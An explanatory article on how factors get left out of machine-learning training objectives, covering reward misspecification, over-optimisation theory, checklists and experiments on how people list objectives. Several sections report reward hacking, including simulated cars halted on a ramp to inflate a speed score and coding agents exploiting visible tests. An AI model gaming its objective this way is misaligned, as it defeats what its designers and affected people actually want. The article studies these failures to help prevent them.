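# Omitted considerations in machine-learning training objectives, and checklists meant to catch them

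## What a training objective is and how something gets left out

In machine learning, a training procedure repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a program to raise a score or reduce an error. The people who build the system choose the training objective, which includes the quantity to maximise or minimise, its terms, the importance of each term, and the data that define a right answer. A factor that matters to the designers, or to the people the system affects, does not affect the result unless the objective reflects it in some way. Researchers and companies have written checklists, question lists and forms to help developers notice factors they would otherwise overlook.

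### A car that counts minutes and dollars

Suppose a company wants a car to plan its own routes. The planner tries out trips in a simulator, and a rule subtracts one point for every minute and two points for every dollar of fuel and tolls. This is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The rule is the reward function, which assigns a number to each step of behaviour, and the system learns to maximise the total. Minutes and dollars are the attributes, the factors that the rule measures, and one and two are their weights.

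The ring road takes 15 minutes and costs 3 dollars, for a total of −21. A street past a school takes 13 minutes and costs 2 dollars, for a total of −17, so the car learns to take the street. There it passes 30 pedestrians so closely that they wait or step back, while on the ring road it passes none. The total does not include this difference. If the company had subtracted 0.2 points per pedestrian, the street would have scored −23 and the car would have learned to take the ring road.

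Another part of the planner is a model trained on records of past trips to predict how long a street will take to travel. Each trip has a label, which is the recorded answer, in this case the trip's duration in minutes. A loss function turns the difference between the prediction and the label into a penalty, for instance by squaring it, and training reduces the average penalty. The labels are as much a part of the training objective as the loss function, because they determine what counts as correct.

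Designers often cannot measure what they care about, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. This is also true for large language models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) distinguishes the true objective, which nobody observes, from the score used in training, which developers build from human annotations, AI labels or programs that verify answers. The score is misspecified whenever it ranks outcomes differently from the true objective. For example, the car's reward function ranks the school street above the ring road, but its designers might well reverse that order if they considered pedestrians.

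*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) illustrates its method with a driving task whose aims reduce to time, cost, collisions and passenger discomfort. People outside the car matter only if the car hits something, and the suggested measure for collisions is the vehicle's peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). A car can make a pedestrian jump back without a spike in either. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a self-driving car that its makers have carefully tested for yielding to pedestrians but that still splashes them, because driving fast through puddles minimises travel time. Navigation apps affect people outside the car on a larger scale. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (Biderman and Scheirer, 2020) counts residents whose neighbourhoods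 fill with rerouted drivers among the stakeholders of Google Maps and Waze.

### Where the designer chooses

The car's reward function is only one of the places where pedestrians can be left out. *Learning by Design* (Enni and Assent, 2021) divides model development into eight choices. The right-hand column below applies each choice to the car.

| Choice | What the designer decides | Pedestrians drop out if |
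|---|---|---|
| High-level objective | What the model is for | the brief is "quick, cheap trips" |
| Training data | Which examples show the desired behaviour | the simulator contains nobody on foot |
| Data representation | Which features of the examples matter | the map has tolls and speed limits but no schools or crossings |
| Model type | What kinds of pattern the model can use | the model cannot treat a street differently when school closes |
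| Optimisation objective | How to rank competing versions of the model | the score has no term for them |
| Learning algorithm | How to search for the best version | a term for them does not suit the search method, so the team drops it |
| Output | What form the result takes | the screen shows only minutes and dollars |
| Performance evaluation | How to judge the model in use | the test covers only arrival times and costs |

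The training objective consists of the optimisation objective and the labels in the training data. Enni and Assent warn that if the training objective fails to account for an important goal or constraint, the resulting model may be inconsistent with that goal. They also note that developers quite often revise their other choices to suit a powerful learning algorithm, even when the revised choices represent the task less accurately. A factor included early in the design can therefore be dropped later for computational reasons.

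Deciding what to predict is a choice of values. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), a study of bail decisions, predicts defendants' behaviour and, separately, what judges would decide. A good prediction of one may be a poor prediction of the other. The paper lists "specifying the scope of payoff functions" among the conditions for getting value from prediction tools, which amounts to stating which gains and losses count.

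Enni and Assent use an image classifier as their running example, and their scheme has no entry for two choices that reinforcement learning adds, the discount factor and the termination conditions. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) name both as parts of the problem that a designer specifies.

The discount factor is a number, usually just below one, that multiplies a reward once for every time step of delay, so it sets how much later rewards count. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox considers a car that acts every tenth of a second. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 23 seconds away keeps 10% of its value, and one 46 seconds away keeps 1%. A jam that the car causes at a crossing one minute after a turn would therefore hardly affect the choice to turn, even if the reward function had a term for jams. With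 a factor of 0.999, a reward keeps 10% of its value at nearly four minutes. Knox advises against discounting in the definition of any task that has a natural end, as a drive does.

Termination conditions determine when an episode, one complete run of the task, ends. If the episode ends when the passenger gets out, the car loses no points for then stopping across a pedestrian crossing. Ending the episode also stops any penalties that build up over time. Suppose a crash carries a 10-point penalty and ends the episode, and each minute in traffic carries a one-point penalty. A car facing an hour in traffic would lose 60 points by arriving, but only about 11 by crashing in the first minute.

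### Omission, wrong weight and poor proxy

Three different faults can send the car down the school street. The company's objective may have no term for pedestrians, which is an omission. It may have a term with the wrong weight. At 0.05 points per pedestrian, the school street totals −18.5 and still scores higher than the ring road, which wins only when the weight is above about 0.13. Or the objective may put a sensible weight on a poor proxy, such as pedestrian injuries reported to the insurer. That count is zero on nearly every trip, which leaves the totals unchanged.

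Omitting an attribute is arithmetically the same as giving it a weight of zero, so Knox and colleagues treat a missing attribute as indifference to it. But an omission is harder to find than a wrong number. Someone reviewing the weights will see the 0.05 and can ask whether it is too small, and someone who doubts the insurer's figures can compare them with what happens on the street. When an attribute is missing, there is no number to question, so the reviewer has to know about it from another source.

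*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts faulty reward functions into three types, with no separate type for omission. In "misweighting", the reward function includes the right factors but gives them the wrong relative importance. In an "ontological" fault, the designer uses a different measure for the same concept, such as average speed instead of commuting time for traffic congestion. In a fault of "scope", the measure covers too small an area, as when a city monitors only its highways and pushes congestion onto local streets. One of the paper's test cases is a simulated pandemic policy whose reward function ignores political cost. The paper classifies this fault as ontological, which is an awkward fit because political cost is a further factor that the reward function lacks, not another way to measure health or the economy. The highway example is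 arguably an omission too, at least for the people who live on the local streets.

### Unthought-of, unmeasured, overruled

An omitted consideration is a factor that the objective leaves out but that the designers or the people affected would on reflection call relevant. It can be missing because nobody raised it, because somebody raised it but had no usable way to measure it, or because the team set it aside.

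Some considerations are left out because nobody thought of them. A robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea once sucked in the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, and Saisubramanian and colleagues note that this hazard emerged only after the product reached Asia. They say developers miss such side effects because they are hard to identify in advance, products end up in settings unlike those of the tests, and people and cultures differ in what they mind. They think it is infeasible to anticipate every side effect at design time, and if they are right, no list prepared in advance will be complete.

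A consideration is unmeasured when the designers know about it but cannot put a number on it. Pan and colleagues give the example of recommender systems, whose engineers would like to serve users' well-being but use clicks or watch time instead. Sometimes a project stops because the team cannot find a usable measure. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists in education and health care about how they choose a target variable, the quantity a model learns to predict. One had wanted to flag general-clinic patients at risk of coeliac disease, but the only patients with test results were those who already looked ill to a doctor. The team could not solve this problem, and the work stopped. Shi and Knox suggest breaking an unmeasurable aim into more concrete parts that can be measured. For the car, consideration for pedestrians might become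 passing distance and waiting time at crossings. This will not always work, and Knox accepts in a lecture that a learning system cannot measure some of the outcomes people value.

An overruled consideration is one that somebody raised and the team, or a person with more authority, set aside. The reasons in Guerdan and colleagues' interviews are mostly mundane. The head of a team that built essay-scoring software considered a model with several targets, which would have captured good writing better, but gave it up because the code became unreliable. Another participant abandoned a richer measure of student engagement after engineers and product managers distrusted it because it contradicted what they already believed. A third, who was modelling the complications of diabetes, replaced heart disease with kidney function, largely because heart disease proved hard to predict. An overruled consideration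 is not necessarily right, and this replacement may have been reasonable because the project was only meant to demonstrate a method.

Rank and job security also matter. In the survey behind *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), 25% of the software practitioners who answered felt they had no power to step in when something about their employer's product seemed unethical, and 19% were unsure whether more senior colleagues would consider their concerns. In *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues found that even relatively powerful engineers often could not get their concerns resolved.

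A checklist reminds people of considerations, so it directly addresses only the ones nobody had thought of. If a team had overlooked pedestrians, a reminder helps immediately. It doesn't directly help if the team had thought of them but has no sensor to record how closely the car passes, or if a manager has already decided that pedestrians can wait for the next version. Widder and colleagues make a related point about ethics interventions in general, arguing that they must help people build the power to resolve issues as well as identify them.

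A checklist may affect a training objective indirectly, because a team that notices a gap before it collects data can still arrange to measure the missing factor. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) developed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. The practitioners thought a checklist could give more influence to individuals who advocate for fairness, provided that it fitted the team's existing work and the organisation's culture supported it. Their expectations are weaker evidence than a record of teams reversing decisions because of a checklist.

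The reasons for leaving something out overlap in practice. An engineer may never have thought of a consideration that a colleague proposed unsuccessfully a year earlier, and "we cannot measure it" sometimes means that someone decided not to pay for the measurement. An outsider usually cannot tell the reason from the finished reward function, because the formula looks the same in every case.

### Four kinds of aid

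People use the word "checklist" for tools that work quite differently, and evidence about one does not automatically carry over to another.

A master list is a prepared list of possible objectives from which a person ticks those that apply. Knox and colleagues provide material for one by listing what may matter in driving: progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear, the passenger's experience, and effects on the world outside, including those on pedestrians and cyclists. A designer who read this list would see pedestrians mentioned, but would not be reminded of anything its writers had left out.

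A category prompt gives the designer a heading, such as "costs to people outside the vehicle", and the designer has to supply the contents. The answers can include things that no list-writer foresaw, but they depend on what the person answering knows. Microsoft's *AI Fairness Checklist*, which came out of work by Madaio and colleagues, partly uses category prompts. Teams that use it consider the demographic groups among their stakeholders, including people who belong to several groups at once.

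A sanity check is a fixed test of a finished objective for a known kind of flaw. Knox and colleagues devised eight for reward functions, one of which tests for missing attributes. Even that one needs a list of candidate attributes from outside the check, and they refer the reader back to their own list of what matters in driving.

A documentation template is a form on which developers record what they chose and why. Enni and Assent intend their eight questions to be used this way during design, in contrast to Model Cards, which report facts about an existing model, such as its performance and fairness. A template lets later reviewers see the developers' reasons, but developers could fill in every field for the car, truthfully and in detail, without mentioning pedestrians. Enni and Assent want the statement of the high-level objective to cover the data, the task, the purpose and the context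 of use, but they don't list who else the system might affect as a separate item. Templates also help only if people use them, and Biderman and Scheirer reported in 2020 that practitioners had been slow to adopt Datasheets for Datasets, a comparable form for training data.

Guerdan and colleagues reviewed the toolkits and responsible-AI checklists available to data scientists and found that these often help only after someone has chosen the target variable. The researchers knew of only two systems built specifically to support that choice.

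## Theory: what optimisation does to a factor the objective omits

The car in the driving example disturbed pedestrians because the quicker, cheaper street ran past a school. If the ring road had been quicker and cheaper, the same reward function would have done them no harm. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when an incomplete objective is bound to do harm, whatever method the optimiser uses. Their answer depends on scarcity, because when everything people value draws on the same limited resources, an optimiser can keep raising the factors in its objective only by taking from the factors outside it.

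### Three factors and twelve units

Suppose 12 units of a resource, such as a budget, are divided among three things that matter, in amounts a, b and c. The true value of a split is √a + √b + √c, so each extra unit of anything adds less than the one before. The objective counts only √a + √b. The optimiser starts at (2, 2, 8) and moves units out of c, half to a and half to b.

| a, b, c | Score on the objective | True value |
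|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 8 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| 3, 3, 6 | 3.46 | 5.91 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

The score rises at every step. Up to (4, 4, 4) the true value rises too, because c started with more than its share, so anyone comparing the two columns at that stage would have no reason to suspect an omission. After that, each unit taken from c lowers the true value by more than it adds elsewhere. The true value falls by 0.11 between the third and fourth rows and by 0.99 in the last step, and it drops below its starting level only when c has fallen to about 0.9.

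The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines over-optimisation as this pattern, in which the true objective first improves and then worsens as the proxy is optimised. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a similar pattern in language models, where a high score correlates with real quality early in training but not later.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use "sensitivity" for the true value that a little more of an attribute adds, divided by the amount of the shared resource it uses. The sensitivity of a starts at twice that of c. The two are equal at (4, 4, 4), and c's is higher at (5, 5, 2), but optimising the objective still moves units away from c.

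In the same example, if the designers add √c to the objective at half its proper weight, the optimiser ends near (5.3, 5.3, 1.3), where the true value is 5.77. This recovers about four-fifths of the value that the omission lost relative to the best split. A tenth of the proper weight recovers about a fifth. So when values have this shape, including a forgotten factor helps a good deal, even if its weight is far from correct.

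### The theorem and its assumptions

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two main results about omission. One is that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the optimiser could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

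The second result is that optimisation eventually takes true value below any given level, however low, whichever attributes the objective includes, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds if and only if, for every level of value, the feasible states worth at least that much form a compact set (closed and bounded). Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. In the worked example, c cannot go below zero, so the loss from the starting point is limited to 0.76.

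The paper's example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective. As the system optimises that objective, true value rises, levels off and then falls. Optimising any other pair of attributes also ends in a loss of true value.

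Each assumption of the model can fail, and the harm may then shrink or disappear:

- **Every attribute uses up some of the shared resource.** If c cost nothing to keep, removing it would free nothing for a and b, and the optimiser would have no reason to touch it. It would have no reason to protect it either.
- **The optimiser can trade attributes against one another.** A car that earns reward for gentle braking also spares its brake pads, although nobody asked for that. If c always had to equal a, the optimiser in the example would end at (2, 8, 2), worth 5.66, and c would survive.
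- **Trades eventually become bad ones.** If true value were simply a + b + c, every split would be worth 12 and the omission would cost nothing.
- **The omitted attribute can fall low enough.** If a law kept c at 4 or more, the optimiser would stop at (4, 4, 4), the best split. Even a minimum of 1 would leave the final value, 5.69, slightly above the starting one.
- **The objective stays fixed and the optimiser pushes it to the limit.** *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that a trained model almost surely falls short of its objective, because some misclassified images or inferior actions always remain. An optimiser that ran out of ability at (4, 4, 4) would do no harm at all.

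The starting point matters too. Even complete optimisation improves on a start at (0.5, 0.5, 11), which is worth only 4.73. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves a weaker result than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. It shows that behaviour that is optimal for an incomplete reward is suboptimal once the missing term is added, but not whether people end up worse off than before optimisation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem settles that question under its own conditions.

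Errors in an objective do not always lead to harm. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) treats the score as the true value plus an error, and shows that over-optimisation does not occur if the error is independent of the true value and extreme errors are rare enough. When an omitted factor competes for resources, the error is not independent of the true value. In the example, the error is −√c, which changes with every unit the optimiser moves.

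### Does naming every factor solve the problem?

The theorem covers only objectives that drop an attribute entirely. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports Neth's objection that proxies that include every attribute in a simplified form also deserve study. The paper finds conditions under which catastrophic proxies of this kind exist.

The same paper uses a railway junction to show that a controller can be dangerous even if it disagrees with people about only one outcome. Two trains approach, and the controller can send each one straight on or make it turn. People value three of the four outcomes at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, a crash that happens if both trains turn, at 0. A controller that agrees on the first three but values the crash at 1.0 is right about three-quarters of the outcomes, yet a strong optimiser with those values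 will crash the trains. The example proves that such a controller could pass a test of average agreement, but it does not show how often training would produce one. Still, a team could tick every item on a master list and end up with a dangerous objective.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a fixed objective that scores only outcomes leads a sufficiently capable system to catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is safe. For example, an untrained humanoid robot would fall over and lie there, whereas a superintelligent one with an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal. Under these conditions, a safe objective would need an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants, so a longer checklist could not supply it. But limiting capability to the right level gives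 valuable outcomes, much as stopping at (4, 4, 4) does. Marklund and colleagues also point out that most recorded cases of reward hacking, in which a system exploits a gap in its objective, have been benign, and that designers could typically fix them by changing the objective.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies within their model. The first is for the optimiser to hold the omitted attributes at their present level, so that every gain on a suitably chosen objective is a true gain. It is hard to see how a designer would arrange this for a large set of attributes that nobody has listed, and they accept that it is difficult. The second is to revise the objective as the world changes. They prove that, for an optimiser that wastes nothing, an objective made of the attributes with the highest sensitivity brings true gains near the current state.

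By that rule, a and b were the right pair to include at (2, 2, 8), and the mistake was to keep the same objective after (4, 4, 4). A team that answers a checklist well, but only once at the start of a project, could therefore still end up with a harmful objective. The remedy also requires whoever revises the objective to know how much every attribute matters, so it can't account for a factor nobody has thought of.

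### Simulations from 2022, and later results

In 2022, Pan and colleagues tested the effect of a stronger optimiser. They wrote nine faulty reward functions across four simulators (road traffic, a pandemic, the Atari game Riverraid, and insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes), covering the three types of fault described earlier. They trained networks of different sizes on each faulty function, varying the number of parameters by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand, and scored the behaviour on the reward they had designated as true.

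| Simulator | Fault in the reward function | Did true reward fall as networks grew? | Was there a sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too little weight on acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too little weight on lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
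| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

In one traffic task, networks control automated cars joining a motorway from a ramp. Cars controlled by small networks merged, slowing the other traffic slightly. Networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the ramp permanently. This raised the average speed, because the more numerous cars on the motorway no longer had to make room. But it also raised the average commute time, because the passengers on the ramp never left it.

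Two of the nine faults come closest to plain omission. In the pandemic simulator, larger networks tightened restrictions earlier, before the public could see signs of infection. This kept intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but the reward function had no term for the unrest that might follow. In the insulin simulator, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar by giving more insulin. At $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the treatment cost more overall. Whether the extra cost counts as harm depends on the patient. The researchers took the point of view of someone who would choose the cheapest plan, but a wealthier patient might prefer the larger network's treatment.

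Wrong weights lowered the true reward in one case out of four, and the other faults did so in four out of five. This fits the arithmetic above, in which a badly weighted term was better than none, but nine hand-built cases are too few to establish a rule. Whether a fault appears harmless also depends on how one measures strength. In Riverraid, when smooth movement had too little weight, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but longer training first raised it and then lowered it.

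Checking whether the faulty proxy score correlated with the true score would have given little warning, because in most of the settings tested the two correlated positively, both early in training and when the proxy score was highest. The researchers also tried to detect bad behaviour by comparing each network with a smaller one they trusted. Every detector had at least one task on which it ranked a bad policy above an acceptable one less than 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

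These were small networks in simulators, and later work on language models gives mixed evidence on whether more capable models hack rewards more. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) also found a threshold, with reward hacking appearing in one environment only above a certain model size. *SpecBench* (2026), which measures reward hacking in coding agents as the gap between their performance on visible tests and on held-out tests, found the opposite trend. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, but the stronger ones had smaller gaps, although none had a gap of zero.

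The amount of reward a model earns from correct solutions also seems to affect whether it hacks. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studied two small language models that solved problems properly for a while before returning to hacking. On easier problems, one of them never returned to it. When the researchers capped the number of correct solutions that counted towards each update, both models went back to hacking sooner, and sooner still with lower caps.

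These results may be compatible because greater ability helps a system both to exploit a gap in its objective and to work out what the designer meant. Pan and colleagues' networks received only a numerical reward. The coding agents also had a written specification, and *SpecBench* attributes the smaller gaps to stronger models' skill at inferring the intention behind it.

### When a known concern becomes a weight

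*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a team finds a missing concern with a checklist, adding it to the training objective with a suitable weight can make the model worse, even by the standard of the weighted objective.

Autor and colleagues' main example is diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays. If doctors judge a missed case to be 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, engineers commonly multiply the penalty on pneumonia cases by 99 during training. Autor and colleagues compared this with a two-stage method, which trains the model on the unweighted loss and applies the factor of 99 to its predictions afterwards.

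They explain the difference by noting that a loss function determines both which output is best given what the model has learned and how much the model gains by learning more. The weight leads to the right output, but it can reduce the gain from learning more. If the evidence in an X-ray puts the probability of pneumonia at q, the best output under the weighted loss is 99q / (99q + 1 − q), which is 0.92 when q is 10% and 0.99 when q is 50%. The output hardly changes between these two very different patients, so training does little to teach the model to tell them apart. At very low probabilities the effect reverses, and they accept that weighting might help where the early learning is easy.

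In the experiment, a network learned from labelled X-rays of which about 0.3% showed pneumonia. Over five runs, the two-stage method had an average weighted loss of 0.749, 7% lower than the 0.805 for weighted training. Across seven weightings, on X-rays and on a standard set of everyday images, the reduction in loss ranged from 1.4% to 27%. The effect on final diagnoses was smaller. The two-stage method scored about 6% better for pneumonia, but on average it made no difference for an enlarged heart or for infiltration (abnormal patches in the lung).

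These findings don't justify leaving the concern out. When the researchers trained without weights and made no adjustment afterwards, the model did worse on the weighted objective than it did with weighted training. The study also covers only classification, mostly with one class weighted at 99 to 1, and related work by three of the same researchers found small effects when the model had to separate only two classes. The two-stage method also needs a prediction to adjust. A hospital can reweight a predicted probability of pneumonia after training, but if a route planner has never recorded how closely the car passes people, there is no prediction of that distance to adjust.

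### The objective as evidence of what the designer wants

All the results so far apply to a system that takes its objective literally, which is not how people usually treat instructions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to an employment contract, which in theory could state what the worker earns for every action in every circumstance. Economists and lawyers have long accepted that nobody can write such a contract.

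Contracts have gaps for reasons that resemble those for omissions in training objectives. The parties fail to foresee a circumstance (unthought-of), a court could not verify it (unmeasured), or the parties decide that another clause is not worth drafting, which is one way of overruling a consideration. They may also leave a gap on purpose and expect to renegotiate later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, and that designers should plan for them.

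Contract theory predicts that if a school pays teachers by test scores, they will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary may therefore work better. Similarly, a self-driving car might need a weaker reward for speed than its designers could give it, because the reward for accommodating other drivers is unreliable. A team that cannot measure a consideration can still account for it by reducing the reward for whatever competes with it.

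Contracts work despite their gaps because courts and customs fill them. Suppose someone hires a worker to carry boxes across a room, and a vase later appears in her path. The contract does not mention vases, but she walks around the vase because she knows people would blame her for breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would ignore the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need systems that can predict what a community would condemn and treat it as a penalty. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the comparison to language models and calls its implications for them underexplored. Norms also have gaps, since a community may not yet have a rule about a harm that a new technology makes possible.

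Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues formalise the idea in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). An engineer, Alice, writes a reward function for a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She has only dirt and grass in mind, but the robot later meets lava. They assume that Alice was more likely to choose a reward function the better the resulting behaviour served her true aims in the places she had in mind. The probability that she chose it, given her true aims, is proportional to exp(βV), where V is the expected true value of the resulting behaviour on the training map and β represents how good a designer she is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible set of true aims, given her choice.

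Since the training map had no lava, Alice would have chosen the same reward function whether she hated lava or liked it. The robot therefore can't infer her view of lava from her choice, and remains uncertain about it. It then plans cautiously, scoring each step by the lowest reward it gets from a sample of plausible reward functions, and goes around the lava.

The method worked in small grid worlds where 5% of the test map was lava. It worked both when the robot had a lava detector that Alice had never needed and when the robot had only raw sensor readings and Alice had forgotten that lava might exist. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

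The method can therefore handle a factor missing from the reward function, as long as the factor is new and shows up in the data. It would help the car if the training simulator had contained no pedestrians, but only if the car's sensor data distinguished a crowded pavement from an empty one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that the method cannot be expected to work unless the range of reward functions it considers includes a reasonable approximation to the true one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) also starts from a prior over possible true rewards.

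The problem is worse if the simulator did contain pedestrians but the designers never looked at what happened to them. The calculation assumes that the designers chose a reward function that did well in training. If the car brushed past people there, the calculation counts this as evidence that the designers did not mind, even if they had simply overlooked it. The paper acknowledges that its model of the designer's errors is simple and leaves out systematic bias, and forgetting a whole category of people is a systematic error.

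A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid even an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions. Alice could then say what she thinks of lava, which she had never considered until the robot came across it.

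## Experiments on how people list their objectives and which prompts help

Alice left lava out of her reward function because it didn't come to mind, though she would have had an opinion about it if asked. Psychologists and decision analysts have measured how much people leave out when they rely on what comes to mind, and which prompts help them think of more. Their participants were choosing business schools, internships and dissertation topics, or estimating why cars fail to start. None of them was writing a training objective, so the results apply most directly to how a designer decides what should count before writing the formula.

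### Spotting gaps in someone else's list

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012), in *Fault Trees*, a reprint of their 1978 paper, call such trees essential for evaluating how complex systems fail. Their experiments tested whether people notice when some branches are missing.

In one experiment, researchers asked college students to think of 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and to divide the delays among the possible causes. One group received a full tree of causes, with six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a catch-all called "all other problems". Two other groups received trees that lacked three of the six branches. The instructions for every version warned that the named branches probably did not cover all the possibilities.

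Students who noticed the gap should have moved the missing causes into the catch-all. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports how far they did so and adds results for car mechanics with an average of about 15 years of experience. The last column of the table shows the total that people with the full tree gave to the missing branches and the catch-all.

| Who judged | Branches missing | Share given to the catch-all | Share it should have had |
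|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | |
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Even students whose tree had no battery branch assigned less than a quarter of the delays to the catch-all, although students with the full tree considered the battery the most common cause. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about two-fifths of the missing branches' share into the catch-all, while students with the same tree moved about one-sixth. But the groups of mechanics were small, and the mechanics still failed to move most of that share.

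A second experiment gave the same result. People who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start, whatever the cause. If this carries over to training objectives, a short list of possible harms could make a system look safer as well as simpler. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch more important when it was split in two, so the layout of a list might influence the weights a designer chooses.

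Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the small share that people give to the catch-all. The first is availability, meaning that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and a missing branch prompts no examples. The second is ambiguity, because someone who thinks of a cause from a missing branch may assign it to one of the remaining branches. The third is credibility, because people may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important.

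To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied the credibility of the cover story, and observed separately how people came up with causes and how they sorted them into branches. They concluded that availability is a broad threat to such estimates, and that ambiguity adds to the problem when a tree's designers cannot remove it. Credibility explained none of the error, although people had clear ideas about what a credible tree should contain.

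Someone reviewing a driving reward function with terms for time, cost and collisions is in a similar position to the students with the shortened tree. If availability is the main problem, the reviewer needs something that brings the missing items to mind, and a general reminder that the list may be incomplete will probably do little. The comparison is imperfect because the students estimated how often causes occur, while a reviewer judges what matters.

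### How much of their own list people miss

People might do better with their own wishes than with the faults of a car. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested this with a procedure in four steps:

1. Each person lists all the objectives that matter to them in a particular decision.
2. They read a master list of about 30 possible objectives and tick those that matter to them.
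3. They match the entries on their own list to the items they ticked. One entry can match several items, and several entries can match one item.
4. They rank or rate the ticked items by importance.

Suppose a student choosing an internship writes down "good pay", then ticks "compensates me well" and "allows me to meet interesting people" on a master list of objectives. Pay is a self-generated objective because the student thought of it without help, while meeting interesting people is a recognised objective because the student ticked it on the list but hadn't written it down.

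| | First business-school study | Second business-school study | Internship study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable answers | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| State of the decision | Already made | Already made | Still open |
| Items on the master list | 28 | 31 | 29 |
| Items ticked, on average | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Self-generated | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Recognised | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

All the participants were business students. In each study, they had missed slightly more than half of the objectives they later ticked, even though participants in the first two studies had recently faced the decision in real life.

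Participants were better at coming up with the objectives they cared about most. In the first study, students came up with an average of about 3.6 of their five most important objectives on their own, a much higher share than for all the objectives they ticked. But 71% missed at least one of their top five, and 10% missed the one they ranked first.

Students might rank their own entries highly out of pride, or because they assume that anything they thought of must be important. To reduce this bias, students in the second study chose their top ten in class but ranked them by email about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which were their own. Of these students, 79% had missed at least one of their top five objectives, and 35% had missed the most important one. Within the top ten, self-generated objectives had an average rank of 5.1 and recognised ones 5.8, so students considered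 the self-generated ones slightly more important.

Another possibility is that the students didn't try. Bond and colleagues argue that, if so, those who listed the fewest objectives should have recognised the most. In the first study, the correlation between the number listed and the number recognised was slightly positive and not statistically significant. This only partly answers the objection, because students with many concerns will tend to both list and tick more objectives, which could hide an effect of laziness.

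Laziness is a less likely explanation for the omissions in the internship study, because the students, who were interviewing for summer jobs, had a week to think about their objectives. The researchers told them to return to the question several times, encouraged them to consult other people, and sent a reminder after about three days. The students still missed an average of 7.9 of the 14.8 objectives they later ticked. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the importance of the objectives they had missed at 6.8 on average, compared with 7.4 for those they had listed themselves.

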